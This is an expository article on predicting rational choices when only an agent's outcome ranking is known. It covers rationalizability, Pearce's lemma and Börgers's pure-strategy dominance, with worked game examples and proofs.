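# Predicting an agent's behaviour when its utility function is only partly known

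## Outcome rankings, utility functions and rationalizability

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs about the world and its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Game theory applies the same description to several agents whose choices together determine the outcome. An analyst who knows the agents' utility functions can work out which choices a rational agent might make and which it never would.

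Analysts usually know the order in which an agent ranks the outcomes, but not how strongly it prefers one to the next. Many utility functions fit such an order, and a choice that is best under one of them can be a bad mistake under another. Some predictions hold under all of them. The central concept for identifying these predictions is rationalizability, which the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce published independently in 1984 for games in which the players know one another's utility functions.

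### Games and rankings

Bonanno's (2015) textbook, which covers rankings and utility numbers in separate parts, opens with an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Bonanno calls this kind of description a game-frame. It lists the players, their available strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies. It becomes a game only when we add the players' preferences over those outcomes.

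Whether Sarah should steal depends on how she ranks the outcomes. If she cares only about her own money, she ranks $100,000 for herself first and the even split second, and is indifferent between the two outcomes that leave her with nothing. Stealing then weakly dominates splitting, because it is better if Steven splits and no worse if he steals. But if she is fair-minded and wishes Steven well, she may rank the even split first, $100,000 for herself second, $100,000 for Steven third and nothing for anybody last. Splitting then strictly dominates stealing, because it is better whatever Steven does.

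Both conclusions use only an outcome ranking, which orders sure outcomes by preference but doesn't measure how strong each preference is. We can reach them without knowing how much Sarah values fairness in dollars.

A ranking of outcomes is often not enough to predict an agent's choice when the outcomes are uncertain. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a student who prefers an A to a B and a B to a C. The student can do a safe course project, which is sure to earn a B, or a risky one, which will earn either an A or a C. Suppose an A has utility 1 and a C has utility 0, and the risky project is equally likely to earn either, so its expected utility is 1/2. The choice then depends on the utility of a B, which can vary without changing the ranking. For a student who needs at least a B to stay in good standing, it might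 be 0.99, and the student would choose the safe project. For one applying to a programme that accepts only straight As, it might be 0.01, and the student would choose the risky project. For a student in both positions, it might be 0.5, which would leave the student indifferent between the two projects.

### What choices between lotteries add

The missing information is about risk, and choices between risks reveal it. Call any probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In Bonanno's presentation there are four conditions:

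- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons are transitive.
- Between two lotteries that offer only the best and the worst outcome, it prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.
- For every outcome in between, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.
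- Replacing a prize inside a lottery by something the agent finds equally good leaves the lottery equally good.

For a lottery that gives outcomes o₁, …, oₘ with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, the expected utility is p₁U(o₁) + … + pₘU(oₘ), and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is larger. The theorem can yield predictions even when none of the agent's utilities is known. In Bonanno's example, Susan prefers a lottery with a 25% chance of o₂ and a 75% chance of o₃ to one with a 20% chance of o₁ and an 80% chance of o₃. If a, b and c are her utilities for o₁, o₂ and o₃, this preference means that 0.25b + 0.75c > 0.2a + 0.8c, which rearranges to b > 0.8a + 0.2c. So she will also choose o₂ for certain over a lottery with an 80% chance of o₁ and a 20% chance of o₃.

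Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that if U represents an agent's preferences over all lotteries, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The zero and unit of utility are therefore conventions, as on a temperature scale, so an analyst can set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 without assuming anything about the agent.

With k strictly ranked outcomes, the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 by convention. The other k − 2 utilities can take any values strictly between 0 and 1 that preserve the order. Each such choice gives a consistent utility function, meaning one that orders the sure outcomes as the known ranking does. With three outcomes, the consistent utility functions form a line segment, since the middle outcome can have any utility strictly between 0 and 1. With four, they fill a triangle. If the agent is indifferent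 between some outcomes, these share a rank and k is the number of ranks.

When an agent's ranking has only two ranks, its utility function is fully known. The better outcome has utility 1 and the worse has 0, so an expected-utility maximiser picks whatever makes the better one most likely. A game can easily contain one such player and another whose utilities are uncertain.

The free numbers are easy to measure in principle. In Bonanno's method, the analyst asks the agent for its ranking and then, for each intermediate outcome, for the probability p in the third condition above. That p is the outcome's utility, because the matching lottery has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0. In an example with five outcomes, two of them tied in the middle and two tied at the bottom, a single answer of 0.4 completes the utility function. But an analyst can rarely put such questions to a rival firm, a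 foreign government or a stranger.

### When the ranking alone decides between lotteries

A ranking of outcomes often settles a choice between lotteries, even though it doesn't settle the student's choice between the two projects. Suppose one course gives a 50% chance of an A, 30% of a B and 20% of a C, while another gives 30%, 40% and 30%. The first course offers a higher chance of an A (50% against 30%) and of a B or better (80% against 70%).

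Now let b be the unknown utility of a B. The expected utility of any lottery over the three grades is

P(A) + b · P(B) = (1 − b) · P(A) + b · P(B or better).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the chance of an A and the chance of at least a B. The weights depend on b, and both are positive for every consistent utility function. The first course is ahead on both chances, so its weighted average is also higher. The difference is 0.2 − 0.1b, which is never less than 0.1. A student who fears a C and a student who must have an A would therefore both prefer the first course.

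The general relation is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each rank or better, and then every consistent utility function favours it at least weakly. Conitzer gives the reason in terms of moving probability: the dominating lottery can be reached from the other by shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones, and no shift of that kind can lower expected utility. He also shows why the condition cannot be relaxed. If a lottery falls behind at some rank, take a utility function that is 1 for that rank and everything above it and 0 for everything below. Expected utility is then just the chance of reaching the rank, so the lottery that is behind there loses. (Where the ranking is strict, numbers very close to 1 and 0 do the same job.)

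Of the two projects, the risky one has the better chance of an A and the safe one has the better chance of at least a B, so neither dominates the other and the choice depends on b.

### Beliefs and best replies

In a game, the lottery that a strategy produces depends on what the other players do. A player who does not know what the others will do has to form a belief, which is a probability distribution over what they might do. A best reply to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected utility given that belief. A player is called rational here only in the sense that she plays a best reply to some belief she holds.

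In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argued that rationality alone does not lead players to Nash equilibrium, which economists had used for decades to predict play. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Players choose without knowing each other's choices, so they can only optimise against what they expect, and Nash equilibrium also requires those expectations to be correct. Bernheim also argued that repeating the game does not solve this problem, because players who know it will be repeated are playing a different, larger game.

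Bernheim asked what follows if each player treats the others' choices as uncertain events and maximises expected utility, and if everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This assumption is called common belief in rationality, though Bernheim states it as common knowledge. It restricts beliefs as well as choices. If A assigns some probability to B's playing a certain strategy, A must be able to identify a belief B could hold that would make the strategy a best reply, and that belief must be justifiable in the same way, without end. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what can be inferred about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and the information they have. Both arrived at the same concept, rationalizability.

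In a game with finitely many strategies, the rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated deletion. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do. Each later round does the same in the smaller game that remains, where beliefs can only be about the others' surviving strategies. The process stops when a round removes nothing.

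A game may have many rationalizable strategies. Bernheim gives a game in which the only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing their second strategy, yet each player's first and third strategies are also rationalizable. The players can justify these with a circular chain of forecasts, in which A expects one thing of B because A thinks B expects another thing of A, and so on until the chain returns to its start. If both stick to their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, each can expect a payoff of 3.5, against 3 in the equilibrium, so it is hard to call that behaviour irrational.

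Weakly dominated strategies can also survive. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two people each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. Yet naming 7 is a best reply to the belief that the opponent will name 8, naming 8 is a best reply to 9, and so on, so every integer is rationalizable. A player who names 7 has to be certain that the opponent will not go lower. Bernheim considers such certainty implausible but not inconsistent, and rationalizability excludes only what is inconsistent.

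### Pearce's lemma

Pearce proved that in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, a strategy is not a best reply to any belief exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. A mixed strategy leaves the choice among a player's ordinary (pure) strategies to a random device with fixed probabilities. We can therefore find the strategies that are never best replies by comparing strategies with each other, instead of checking each one against every possible belief.

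Long (2024), in *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory*, illustrates the lemma with a player who can choose U, M or D against an opponent choosing L or R. U earns her 6 against L and 0 against R, M earns 2 and 5, and D earns 3 either way. If she gives L probability q, her expected utilities are 6q from U, 5 − 3q from M and 3 from D. U and M both yield 10/3 at q = 5/9, and at every other q one of them yields more than 10/3, so D is never a best reply. A mixture of U with probability 1/3 and M with probability 2/3 does indeed beat D, earning 10/3 against both L and R. Neither U nor M does this alone, since U is worse than D against R and M is worse than D against L.

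One direction of the lemma is easy. If a mixture beats D against each thing the opponent can do, it beats D on average under any belief, so at least one of the pure strategies in the mixture must beat D under that belief. The converse is harder to prove. Bernheim's proof, as Long reports, separates sets of payoff vectors by a hyperplane, while Pearce's uses the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. The minimax proof uses a side game in which the player's payoff is the amount by which she outdoes D, and the opponent tries to minimize it. If D is never a best reply, then for every mixture the opponent could choose, she has a strategy that gives her a positive gain. By the minimax theorem, she then also has a single mixture that guarantees her a positive gain whatever the opponent does, and that mixture strictly dominates D.

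Long also shows that the mixture never needs more pure strategies than the opponent has, so against an opponent with two choices it is enough to check single strategies and pairs.

A player facing two opponents may believe that their choices are correlated, for instance because both follow the same news. In an exercise by Bonanno, a strategy is a best reply to the belief that two opponents are equally likely to choose one pair of actions or another, but not to any belief that treats their choices as independent. The lemma extends to three or more players if beliefs may include such correlation. Bernheim ruled out such correlation, arguing that players who choose separately cannot affect each other. His procedure can therefore delete more strategies.

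Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* shows that Bernheim's and Pearce's procedures for finding rationalizable strategies can give different results in infinite games. In a price war between two firms with no costs, where any price above 0 and up to 100 is allowed, Pearce's procedure stops with both firms charging 50. Bernheim's deletes that price too, leaving none, because undercutting it slightly would have been better. The two procedures agree whenever every belief has a best reply, as it always does in finite games.

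### A game solved with full information

The following game has two players, Row and Column. The first number in each cell is Row's utility and the second is Column's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | x, 0 | x, 1 |

Row ranks the outcomes at three levels: (T,L) and (M,R) are best, (T,R) and (M,L) are worst, and both outcomes of B are in between. B is therefore her safe option, like the student's safe project. If her best outcomes have utility 1 and her worst have utility 0, her ranking leaves only the utility of the middle outcomes, x, free to vary between 0 and 1. Column has only two ranks, so on the same scale his ranking fixes his utilities completely.

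Suppose x is 1/3 and both players know it. If Row gives probability q to L, she expects q from T, 1 − q from M and 1/3 from B. The larger of q and 1 − q is always at least 1/2, so B is not a best reply to any belief and is eliminated. Equivalently, playing T and M with probability 1/2 each strictly dominates B, because it earns 1/2 in either column and B earns 1/3.

Column now has to consider only T and M. Against either one, L gives him 1 and R gives him 0, so we eliminate R. Against L, Row gets 1 from T and 0 from M, so we eliminate M. This leaves (T,L) as the only prediction out of the game's six possible combinations.

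Each deletion requires a further layer of belief. Deleting B requires only that Row is rational. Deleting R requires Column to be rational and to believe that Row is. Deleting M also requires Row to believe that Column is rational and that he believes she is. Bernheim doubted that real people check more than a few layers, but this game requires no more than three.

The size of x matters only for the deletion of B. B can be deleted because 1/3 is less than 1/2, the most that any mixture of T and M can guarantee. The other two deletions require only the rankings, because they compare a best outcome with a worst one.

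Bonanno discusses this kind of step in a game of his own, where he first deletes a strategy of Player 1 that is dominated only by a mixture of her other strategies, then a strategy of Player 2, and so on. If Player 2 believes that Player 1 is rational but knows only her ranking of the outcomes, he cannot make the first deletion, because he cannot tell that the strategy would be irrational for her. So it need not be irrational for him to play the strategy that he would otherwise have ruled out. Bonanno thinks the assumption that players know each other's utilities is "often (almost always?) very unrealistic". In the game above, Row knows her own x and will not play B. If Column knows only her ranking, he cannot rule B out, and the two later deletions depend on his doing so.

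### Whose ignorance

In each of these stories, someone lacks information about utilities, and it matters a great deal who. Two games from Conitzer show the difference. Player 1's utilities in the first game are below, with those in the second game in brackets where they differ.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 7.8 (7.9) | 9.1 (9.2) | 6 |
| **Bottom** | 8.1 (8.2) | 8.8 (8.9) | 7 |

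Player 2's utilities are the same in both games. Against Top he gets 9 from Left or Center and 0 from Right, and against Middle or Bottom he gets 6 from Left or Center and 7 from Right. Player 1's utilities differ by at most 0.1 between the games, and Player 1 ranks the outcomes in the same order in both.

In the first game, Top is a best reply to the belief that Left and Center are equally likely. It earns an expected 8.5, against 8.45 for Middle or Bottom. Every other strategy is also a best reply to some belief, so all six are rationalizable and the theory rules out no outcome. In the second game, which differs from the first by a tenth of a unit of utility, an equal mixture of Middle and Bottom earns 8.05, 9.05 and 6.5, which beats Top in every column. Eliminating Top, then Left and Center, then Middle leaves only (Bottom, Right) as the theory's single prediction.

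An analyst may know only the players' rankings of outcomes, while the players know each other's utility functions in full. The players then reason exactly as Bernheim and Pearce describe. To be safe, the analyst has to solve the game for each utility function consistent with the rankings and exclude only the strategies that are never rationalizable. In Conitzer's pair of games, this excludes nothing, because the first game might be the true one.

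Uncertainty among the players themselves also changes how they reason within the game. Suppose Player 1 thinks they are playing the first game and Player 2 thinks they are playing the second. She may well choose Top and he will choose Right, which gives both of them 0, the worst result for either. Player 2 cannot discover the mistake from his own utilities, since they are the same in both games. Even an outside analyst who knew all the true utilities could not rule out this result if the players did not know them.

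Standard rationalizability rules out this kind of ignorance by assuming that the players' utility functions are common knowledge. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* describes the concept as what follows when the players' rationality and the structure of the game, which includes the utility functions, "and nothing more", are common knowledge. Bernheim stated the assumption openly but called it inessential, noting that an earlier version of his paper had allowed for incomplete information. That seems right for his method, since a player can form beliefs about utilities as well as about strategies. But the assumption matters a great deal for the prediction, as Bonanno's remark shows. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) contrasts Bernheim and Pearce, who take the utility functions to be common knowledge, with Tilman Börgers, who in 1993 assumed common knowledge of the rankings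 only and arrived at a different form of dominance, between pure strategies.

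## Choices that are best for some utility function and some belief

If Row maximises expected utility, an analyst who knows only her ranking of the outcomes can still exclude some of her strategies. The analyst can exclude every strategy except those that are a best reply for some utility function consistent with that ranking and some belief about Column's play, since Row might have that utility function and that belief. There are infinitely many such pairs to check, but Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, replaced this search with a comparison of ranks.

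His test looks at one player at a time. It assumes that Row is rational, but not that she thinks Column is.

### Comparing strategies on every set of columns

Weak dominance compares two strategies against everything the opponent might do, but we can also compare them against only some of the opponent's strategies. Let Q be a non-empty set of Column's strategies. Row's strategy t weakly dominates s on Q if Row ranks the outcome of t at least as high as the outcome of s against every strategy in Q, and higher against at least one. A strategy s is Börgers-dominated if, on every non-empty Q, some pure strategy weakly dominates it. The dominating strategy can be different for each Q.

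Börgers's theorem is that a strategy is a best reply for some consistent utility function and some belief exactly when it is not Börgers-dominated.

Sarah's choice in *Golden Balls* shows why the definition covers every set. If she cares only about her own money, stealing weakly dominates splitting, but the two tie if Steven steals. On the set that contains only "Steven steals", neither choice dominates the other. Splitting is therefore not Börgers-dominated, and it is a best reply if she is certain that Steven will steal. So an analyst who knows that Sarah cares only about her own money still cannot rule out that she will split.

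Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, calls Börgers dominance "inherent weak dominance". It still holds when we narrow down what the opponent might do, because its definition already covers every smaller set of columns. Ordinary weak dominance can stop holding, as it does for Sarah. Applying the same definition to strict dominance would give nothing new, because a strategy that is better against every column is also better against every column in any smaller set.

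When a set has only one column, weakly dominating s means doing strictly better than s there. A Börgers-dominated strategy is therefore strictly worse than some other strategy against each column taken alone, as Guarino (2023) points out in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*. This gives a quick first check: any strategy that is best against at least one column is not Börgers-dominated.

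In the game from the previous section, Row ranks her outcomes as follows, with 3 the best rank and 1 the worst.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 1 |
| **M** | 1 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | 2 |

T is best against L and M is best against R, so both survive the quick check. B is never best against a known column, so we have to compare it with T and M on the set {L, R}. T does worse than B against R, and M does worse than B against L, so neither weakly dominates B on that set and B survives too. We could delete B when we knew that x, the utility of the middle outcomes, was 1/3. But if Row thinks L and R equally likely, T and M each earn 1/2 and B earns x, so B is a best reply whenever x is at least 1/2. An analyst who knows only the ranking can't rule that out and has to keep B.

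### Why the test is exact

To prove one direction of the theorem, suppose s is a best reply for some consistent utility function u and some belief. Let Q be the set of columns to which the belief gives positive probability. If a pure strategy t weakly dominated s on Q, then t would have at least as high a utility as s against every column in Q and a higher one against at least one. Since every column in Q has positive probability, t would have a strictly higher expected utility than s, and s would not be a best reply. Hence no pure strategy weakly dominates s on Q, so s is not Börgers-dominated.

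For the converse we have to produce a utility function and a belief. Suppose s is not Börgers-dominated. Then there is a set Q, with n columns, on which no pure strategy weakly dominates s. Number the ranks upward from the worst, which is rank 1, and choose a number ε between 0 and 1. Give an outcome of rank r the utility

u(r) = −ε^r.

These utilities are all negative and get closer to zero as the rank rises, so better outcomes have higher utility and u is consistent with the ranking.

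Now let r(q) be the rank that s obtains against column q. We give each q in Q a probability proportional to ε^(−r(q)) and every other column probability zero, so Row thinks a column in Q is more likely the better s does against it. Dividing the weights ε^(−r(q)) by their sum would turn them into probabilities, but it would also scale every strategy's expected utility by the same factor, so we can skip this step when comparing strategies.

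With these weights, s contributes the same amount against every column in Q:

ε^(−r(q)) × (−ε^(r(q))) = −1.

A rival strategy that obtains rank r′ against q contributes −ε^(r′ − r(q)). There are three cases:

- If r′ equals r(q), the rival also contributes −1.
- If r′ is higher, the rival contributes something between −1 and 0, so it gains less than 1 over s.
- If r′ is lower, the rival contributes −1/ε or less, so it loses at least 1/ε − 1.

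A rival that ties with s on all of Q has the same expected utility as s. Any other rival must do worse than s against some column in Q, because otherwise it would weakly dominate s on Q. It loses at least 1/ε − 1 against that column and gains less than 1 against each of the other n − 1 columns. If ε is at most 1/n, the loss is at least n − 1, which is more than the total gain. (If n is 1, there are no other columns, so any ε below 1 works.) So no rival has a higher expected utility than s.

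A small example shows the construction at work. Suppose there are four ranks, with 4 the best.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 4 | 2 |
| **b** | 1 | 4 |

An analyst who treated the ranks as utilities would wrongly exclude s. Playing a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6 would then earn 2.2 against L and 3.2 against R, while s would earn 2 and 3, so the mixture would strictly dominate s.

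Ruling out s would be a mistake, because neither a nor b weakly dominates it on {L, R}. Row does worse with a than with s against R, and worse with b than with s against L. There are two columns, so we can set ε to 1/2. Ranks 1 to 4 then have utilities −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and −1/16. The weights on L and R are 4 and 8, so Row gives them probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Her expected utility is about −0.167 from s, −0.188 from a and −0.208 from b, so s is her best choice.

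The same proof covers a cautious player, who gives every column positive probability. Q is then always the full set of columns, and a strategy is a best reply for some consistent utility function exactly when no pure strategy weakly dominates it in the ordinary sense. Sarah could no longer justify splitting, because stealing is better for her if there is any chance that Steven will split.

With three or more players, we can read each column as a combination of the other players' choices. The proof still works, provided we allow the player to believe those choices are correlated. Apt's definition fits this case because his Q can be any set of combinations. Guarino's definition, which he takes from Börgers's article, allows only sets formed by choosing some strategies for each opponent separately and taking all their combinations. The two definitions agree for two players but can differ for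 three.

Suppose that two opponents each go left or right. Strategy s always gives the player her middle outcome. Strategy c gives the middle outcome if the opponents go the same way and the best if they don't. Strategy a gives the best outcome if both go left, b gives it if both go right, and otherwise each gives the worst. If the player is sure that the opponents will go the same way but has no idea which way, s can be a best reply, because c gives the same outcome and a and b risk the worst. Yet some strategy weakly dominates s on every set that Guarino's definition admits. If the set contains only one combination, and the opponents go the same way in it, a or b is better than s. Every other admissible set contains a combination in which they go different ways, where c is better than s, and c is never worse.

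### How risk-averse the player may have to be

The utility function in the proof describes an extremely risk-averse player who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome. Each step up the ranking adds only a fraction ε of what the step below it added. With four ranks and ten columns, ε is 1/10. If the utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the second-worst outcome has utility 0.901 and the second-best 0.991. The player would therefore prefer the second-worst outcome for certain to a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst.

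Economists usually compare risk attitudes as Menahem Yaari did in 1969. *The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) studies how changes in utility functions enlarge or shrink the set of undominated options. In its version of Yaari's definition, agent A is more risk-averse than agent B if B would accept a lottery in place of a sure outcome whenever A would. The outcomes need not be sums of money, so the definition also applies to grades or the outcomes of a game. By this definition, the player in the proof becomes more risk-averse as ε gets smaller.

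Risk aversion can make a surviving strategy the best choice even if, like B in the running example, it is not the best choice against any particular column. Each rival does worse than the surviving strategy in at least one column. The more a player minds that loss compared with the gains elsewhere, the better the surviving strategy looks.

An analyst who relies on the theorem will therefore not wrongly exclude a strategy, but may keep strategies that only an unusual person would choose. How unusual that person must be depends on the game. The proof uses one method to construct a utility function for every finite game, but a particular strategy may need a much less extreme one. B needs only a utility of 1/2 for the middle outcome, exactly halfway between the worst and the best. In a game with many columns, though, a strategy may be kept only because someone who refuses almost any gamble would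 choose it. If the analyst has reason to think that Row is not like that, a prediction based on the ranking alone is too cautious.

This caution is useful, though, when the aim is to test whether people are rational at all. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use dominance tests of this kind to judge their subjects' rationality without assuming anything about their risk attitudes. If a subject plays a Börgers-dominated strategy, and the experimenter has the subject's ranking of outcomes right, no risk attitude or belief, however odd, makes the choice consistent with expected-utility maximisation. Experimenters could instead measure risk attitudes separately, with choices between lotteries, but Guarino doubts that the results would automatically carry over to a game against other people.

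### What ties change

Börgers dominance lies between strict and weak dominance by pure strategies. If one pure strategy is better than s against every column, it weakly dominates s on every set of columns, so s is Börgers-dominated. If s is Börgers-dominated, some pure strategy weakly dominates it on the full set of columns, which is ordinary weak dominance. Two small games show that neither implication holds in reverse.

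In this game, 3 is again the best rank.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | 2 | 2 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 |
| **b** | 2 | 3 |

No pure strategy strictly dominates s, because a ties with it against R and b ties with it against L. But a is better on {L}, b is better on {R}, and either of them weakly dominates s on {L, R}. So s is Börgers-dominated. A rational player will not choose it because, whatever she believes, at least one column has positive probability, and either a or b does better than s against that column and equally well against the other.

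If b is removed, a still weakly dominates s, but the two give equal payoffs on {R} and no other strategy is available. So s is not Börgers-dominated, and it is a best reply for a player who is certain that Column will play R. Sarah is in this position when she cares only about money.

When b is available, playing a and b with probability 1/2 each also excludes s. Against either column, this mixture gives an even chance of the middle and the best outcome, which is better under every consistent utility function than getting the middle outcome for certain. One of Apt's examples is less simple. It has the following ranks, with the strategies relabelled.

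| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **s** | 1 | 2 |
| **a** | 2 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 3 |

Here b weakly dominates s on {R} and on {L, R}, and a weakly dominates it on {L}, so s is Börgers-dominated. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the middle one x and the best one 1, a mixture that plays a with probability p and b otherwise earns px against L, where s earns 0, and 1 − p against R, where s earns x. The mixture strictly dominates s if p is positive but smaller than 1 − x. When x is 0.5, p = 0.25 works, but when x is 0.9, p has to be below 0.1. A suitable p exists for every x, but the choice of p has to depend on x.

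In general, a Börgers-dominated strategy is never a best reply under any consistent utility function, so by Pearce's lemma, for each of these functions some mixture, possibly a different one each time, dominates the strategy. An analyst who doesn't know Row's utility function can therefore be sure that Row should prefer some mixture to that strategy, but may be unable to identify the mixture.

The definition seems to require a great deal of checking, since n columns form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which is more than a million for twenty columns. Fortunately we can do it in at most n steps:

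1. Start with all the columns and look for a pure strategy that weakly dominates s on them.
2. If there is one, cross out the columns against which it is better than s, and repeat the search on the columns that remain.
3. If this eventually removes every column, s is Börgers-dominated. If the search fails while some columns remain, s is not Börgers-dominated, because nothing weakly dominates it on those columns.

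It doesn't matter which dominating strategy we pick at each step. Suppose no strategy weakly dominates s on a certain set of columns. Any strategy that weakly dominates s on a larger set containing these columns must tie with s on all of them, because otherwise it would weakly dominate s there too. So we never cross out these columns. In Apt's example, we use b to cross out R in the first step and a to cross out L in the second.

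Suppose there are no ties, meaning that Row is never indifferent between the outcomes of two of her strategies against the same column. Then Börgers dominance, weak dominance by a pure strategy and strict dominance by a pure strategy are equivalent. If s is Börgers-dominated, some pure strategy t weakly dominates it on the full set of columns. Since there are no ties, t must be better than s against every column, so t strictly dominates s. We have already seen that strict dominance by a pure strategy implies Börgers dominance.

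Row has no ties of this kind in the running example. B's two outcomes share a rank, but this tie doesn't matter because they occur against different columns. To exclude a strategy in a game without such ties, an analyst who knows only the ranking has to find a single strategy that beats it against every column. The mixture of T and M that eliminated B when x was 1/3 no longer helps, because whether it beats B depends on x.

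Ties are common in games played over several moves. In an example from Guarino, Ann can end the game immediately by taking an outside option. If she does, Bob's two strategies lead to the same outcome, so he is indifferent between them however he ranks the outcomes.

### Undominated options and optimal options

Börgers's theorem links how a strategy compares with other strategies to whether it is best under some utility function and belief. Decision theorists have found many such links, and *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) derives a number of them from one general theorem. In this theorem, an agent has finitely many options and may be in any of a set of situations. A situation could be a belief, a utility function or something else that affects how good the options are. An option is potentially optimal if it is best in at least one situation.

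A potentially optimal option cannot be strictly dominated, even by a mixture of the other options. The argument is the same as for the easy direction of Pearce's lemma, and it holds for any set of situations.

The converse requires further assumptions. Cheng and Börgers assume that the set of situations is convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its members. They also assume that utility is linear, so that an option's expected utility in an averaged situation is the average of its expected utilities in the two original ones. Under these assumptions, an option that no mixture weakly dominates is potentially optimal. For strict dominance, they also assume that the set of situations is compact and that utility varies continuously over it.

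The proof starts with an option that is not best in any situation. Each situation gives a list of the margins by which the other options beat this one, and at least one margin in every list is positive. Convexity and linearity ensure that these lists, plotted as points, form a convex set. This set does not touch the region where no margin is positive, so a hyperplane can separate the two. The hyperplane's direction gives a weight for each of the other options, and the mixture with those weights dominates the original option.

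Cheng and Börgers illustrate this with a game that matches the running example when x is 0.4. If Row gives L probability q, T beats B by q − 0.4 and M beats B by 0.6 − q. The two margins add up to 0.2, so an equal mixture of T and M beats B by 0.1 whatever Row believes.

They also consider the same game with 0.7 in place of 0.4, which shows what convexity contributes. If Row could only be certain of L or certain of R, B would not be potentially optimal, since T earns 1 against L and M earns 1 against R. B would not be dominated either, because no mixture of T and M earns more than 1/2 against both columns. Once Row can also hold the beliefs in between, B is potentially optimal, because it earns 0.7 and the others earn 0.5 when L and R are equally likely.

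The theorem's conditions hold when the utility function is fixed and only beliefs vary, because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Pearce's lemma is therefore a special case of the theorem.

The utility functions that respect a given ranking also form a convex set on their own, since the average of any two respects it too. Cheng and Börgers apply their theorem to lotteries over money, and one of their examples can be adapted to the student from the previous section. The student can choose a safe project that earns a B or a risky one that earns an A or a C with equal probability. Suppose there is also a third project with a 2/9 chance of an A, a 3/9 chance of a B and a 4/9 chance of a C. It is undominated in the sense that neither of the original projects stochastically dominates it, because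 the risky one offers a lower chance of at least a B and the safe one offers no chance of an A.

But no student should choose the third project. If b is the utility of a B, the third project is worth 2/9 + b/3. It is at least as good as the safe project only if b is at most 1/3, and at least as good as the risky one only if b is at least 5/6. No value of b meets both conditions, so it is never best. Choosing the risky project with probability 2/3 and the safe one with probability 1/3 gives each grade a 1/3 chance, which beats the third project by 1/9 for every b. An analyst who compares options only in pairs would miss this. To be potentially optimal, an option must be undominated by mixtures of the alternatives as well as by each alternative alone.

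In Börgers's theorem, the conditions fail because the utility function and the belief both vary. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so if we average the expected utilities from two pairs of utility function and belief, there may be no single pair that gives those averages. Suppose Row in the running example also has a strategy D, which gives her the middle outcome against L and the worst against R. In one situation she is certain of L and x is 0.9. In another she is certain of R and x is 0.1. Averaged over the two situations, T, M and B each have an expected utility of 0.5, and D has 0.45. No single situation gives Row all four of these expected utilities. T has an expected utility of 0.5 only if she thinks L and R are equally likely, and B has 0.5 only if x is 0.5, but D would then have 0.25 instead of 0.45.

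The average describes a player who values the middle outcome at 0.9 if Column plays L and at 0.1 if Column plays R. No consistent utility function can do this, because it assigns each outcome one number, however the outcome came about. Cheng and Börgers meet a similar obstacle when they compare sources of information by how useful the sources are in different decision problems. To average two problems, they let the agent plan an action for each. If a problem may involve only one quantity, such as how much to invest, the combined problem is not allowed because it involves two.

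So their general theorem cannot replace the direct proof of Börgers's result, in which we constructed the utility function and the belief explicitly. If we admitted players whose utility for an outcome depends on what Column does, but who still rank the outcomes in the known order, they could justify only strategies that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same ranking could also justify. This follows from the direct proof, because the argument that excludes Börgers-dominated strategies compares outcomes only within the same column and so applies to these players too.

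## Rationalizability when players know only each other's rankings

Börgers's theorem assumes that Row is rational, but she can believe anything about Column, even that he will play a strategy no rational person with his ranking would choose. If she knows his ranking and believes he is rational, she has to give such strategies probability zero. Some of her strategies may then no longer be justified, and if Column can follow her reasoning, the same may be true of some of his. We trace these consequences by repeatedly deleting Börgers-dominated strategies.

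### Repeating the deletion

In each round, we delete every strategy of either player that is Börgers-dominated in the remaining game. The sets of columns in the definition now contain only surviving columns. We stop when a round deletes nothing.

In the following game, higher numbers are better and only their order matters. Row's number comes first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
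| **D** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Column does better with C than with R against either row, so we delete R. Row then does better with U than with D against both L and C, so we delete D. Column then does better with C than with L against U, so we delete L. Only (U,C) remains of the six combinations, whatever utility functions represent the players' rankings.

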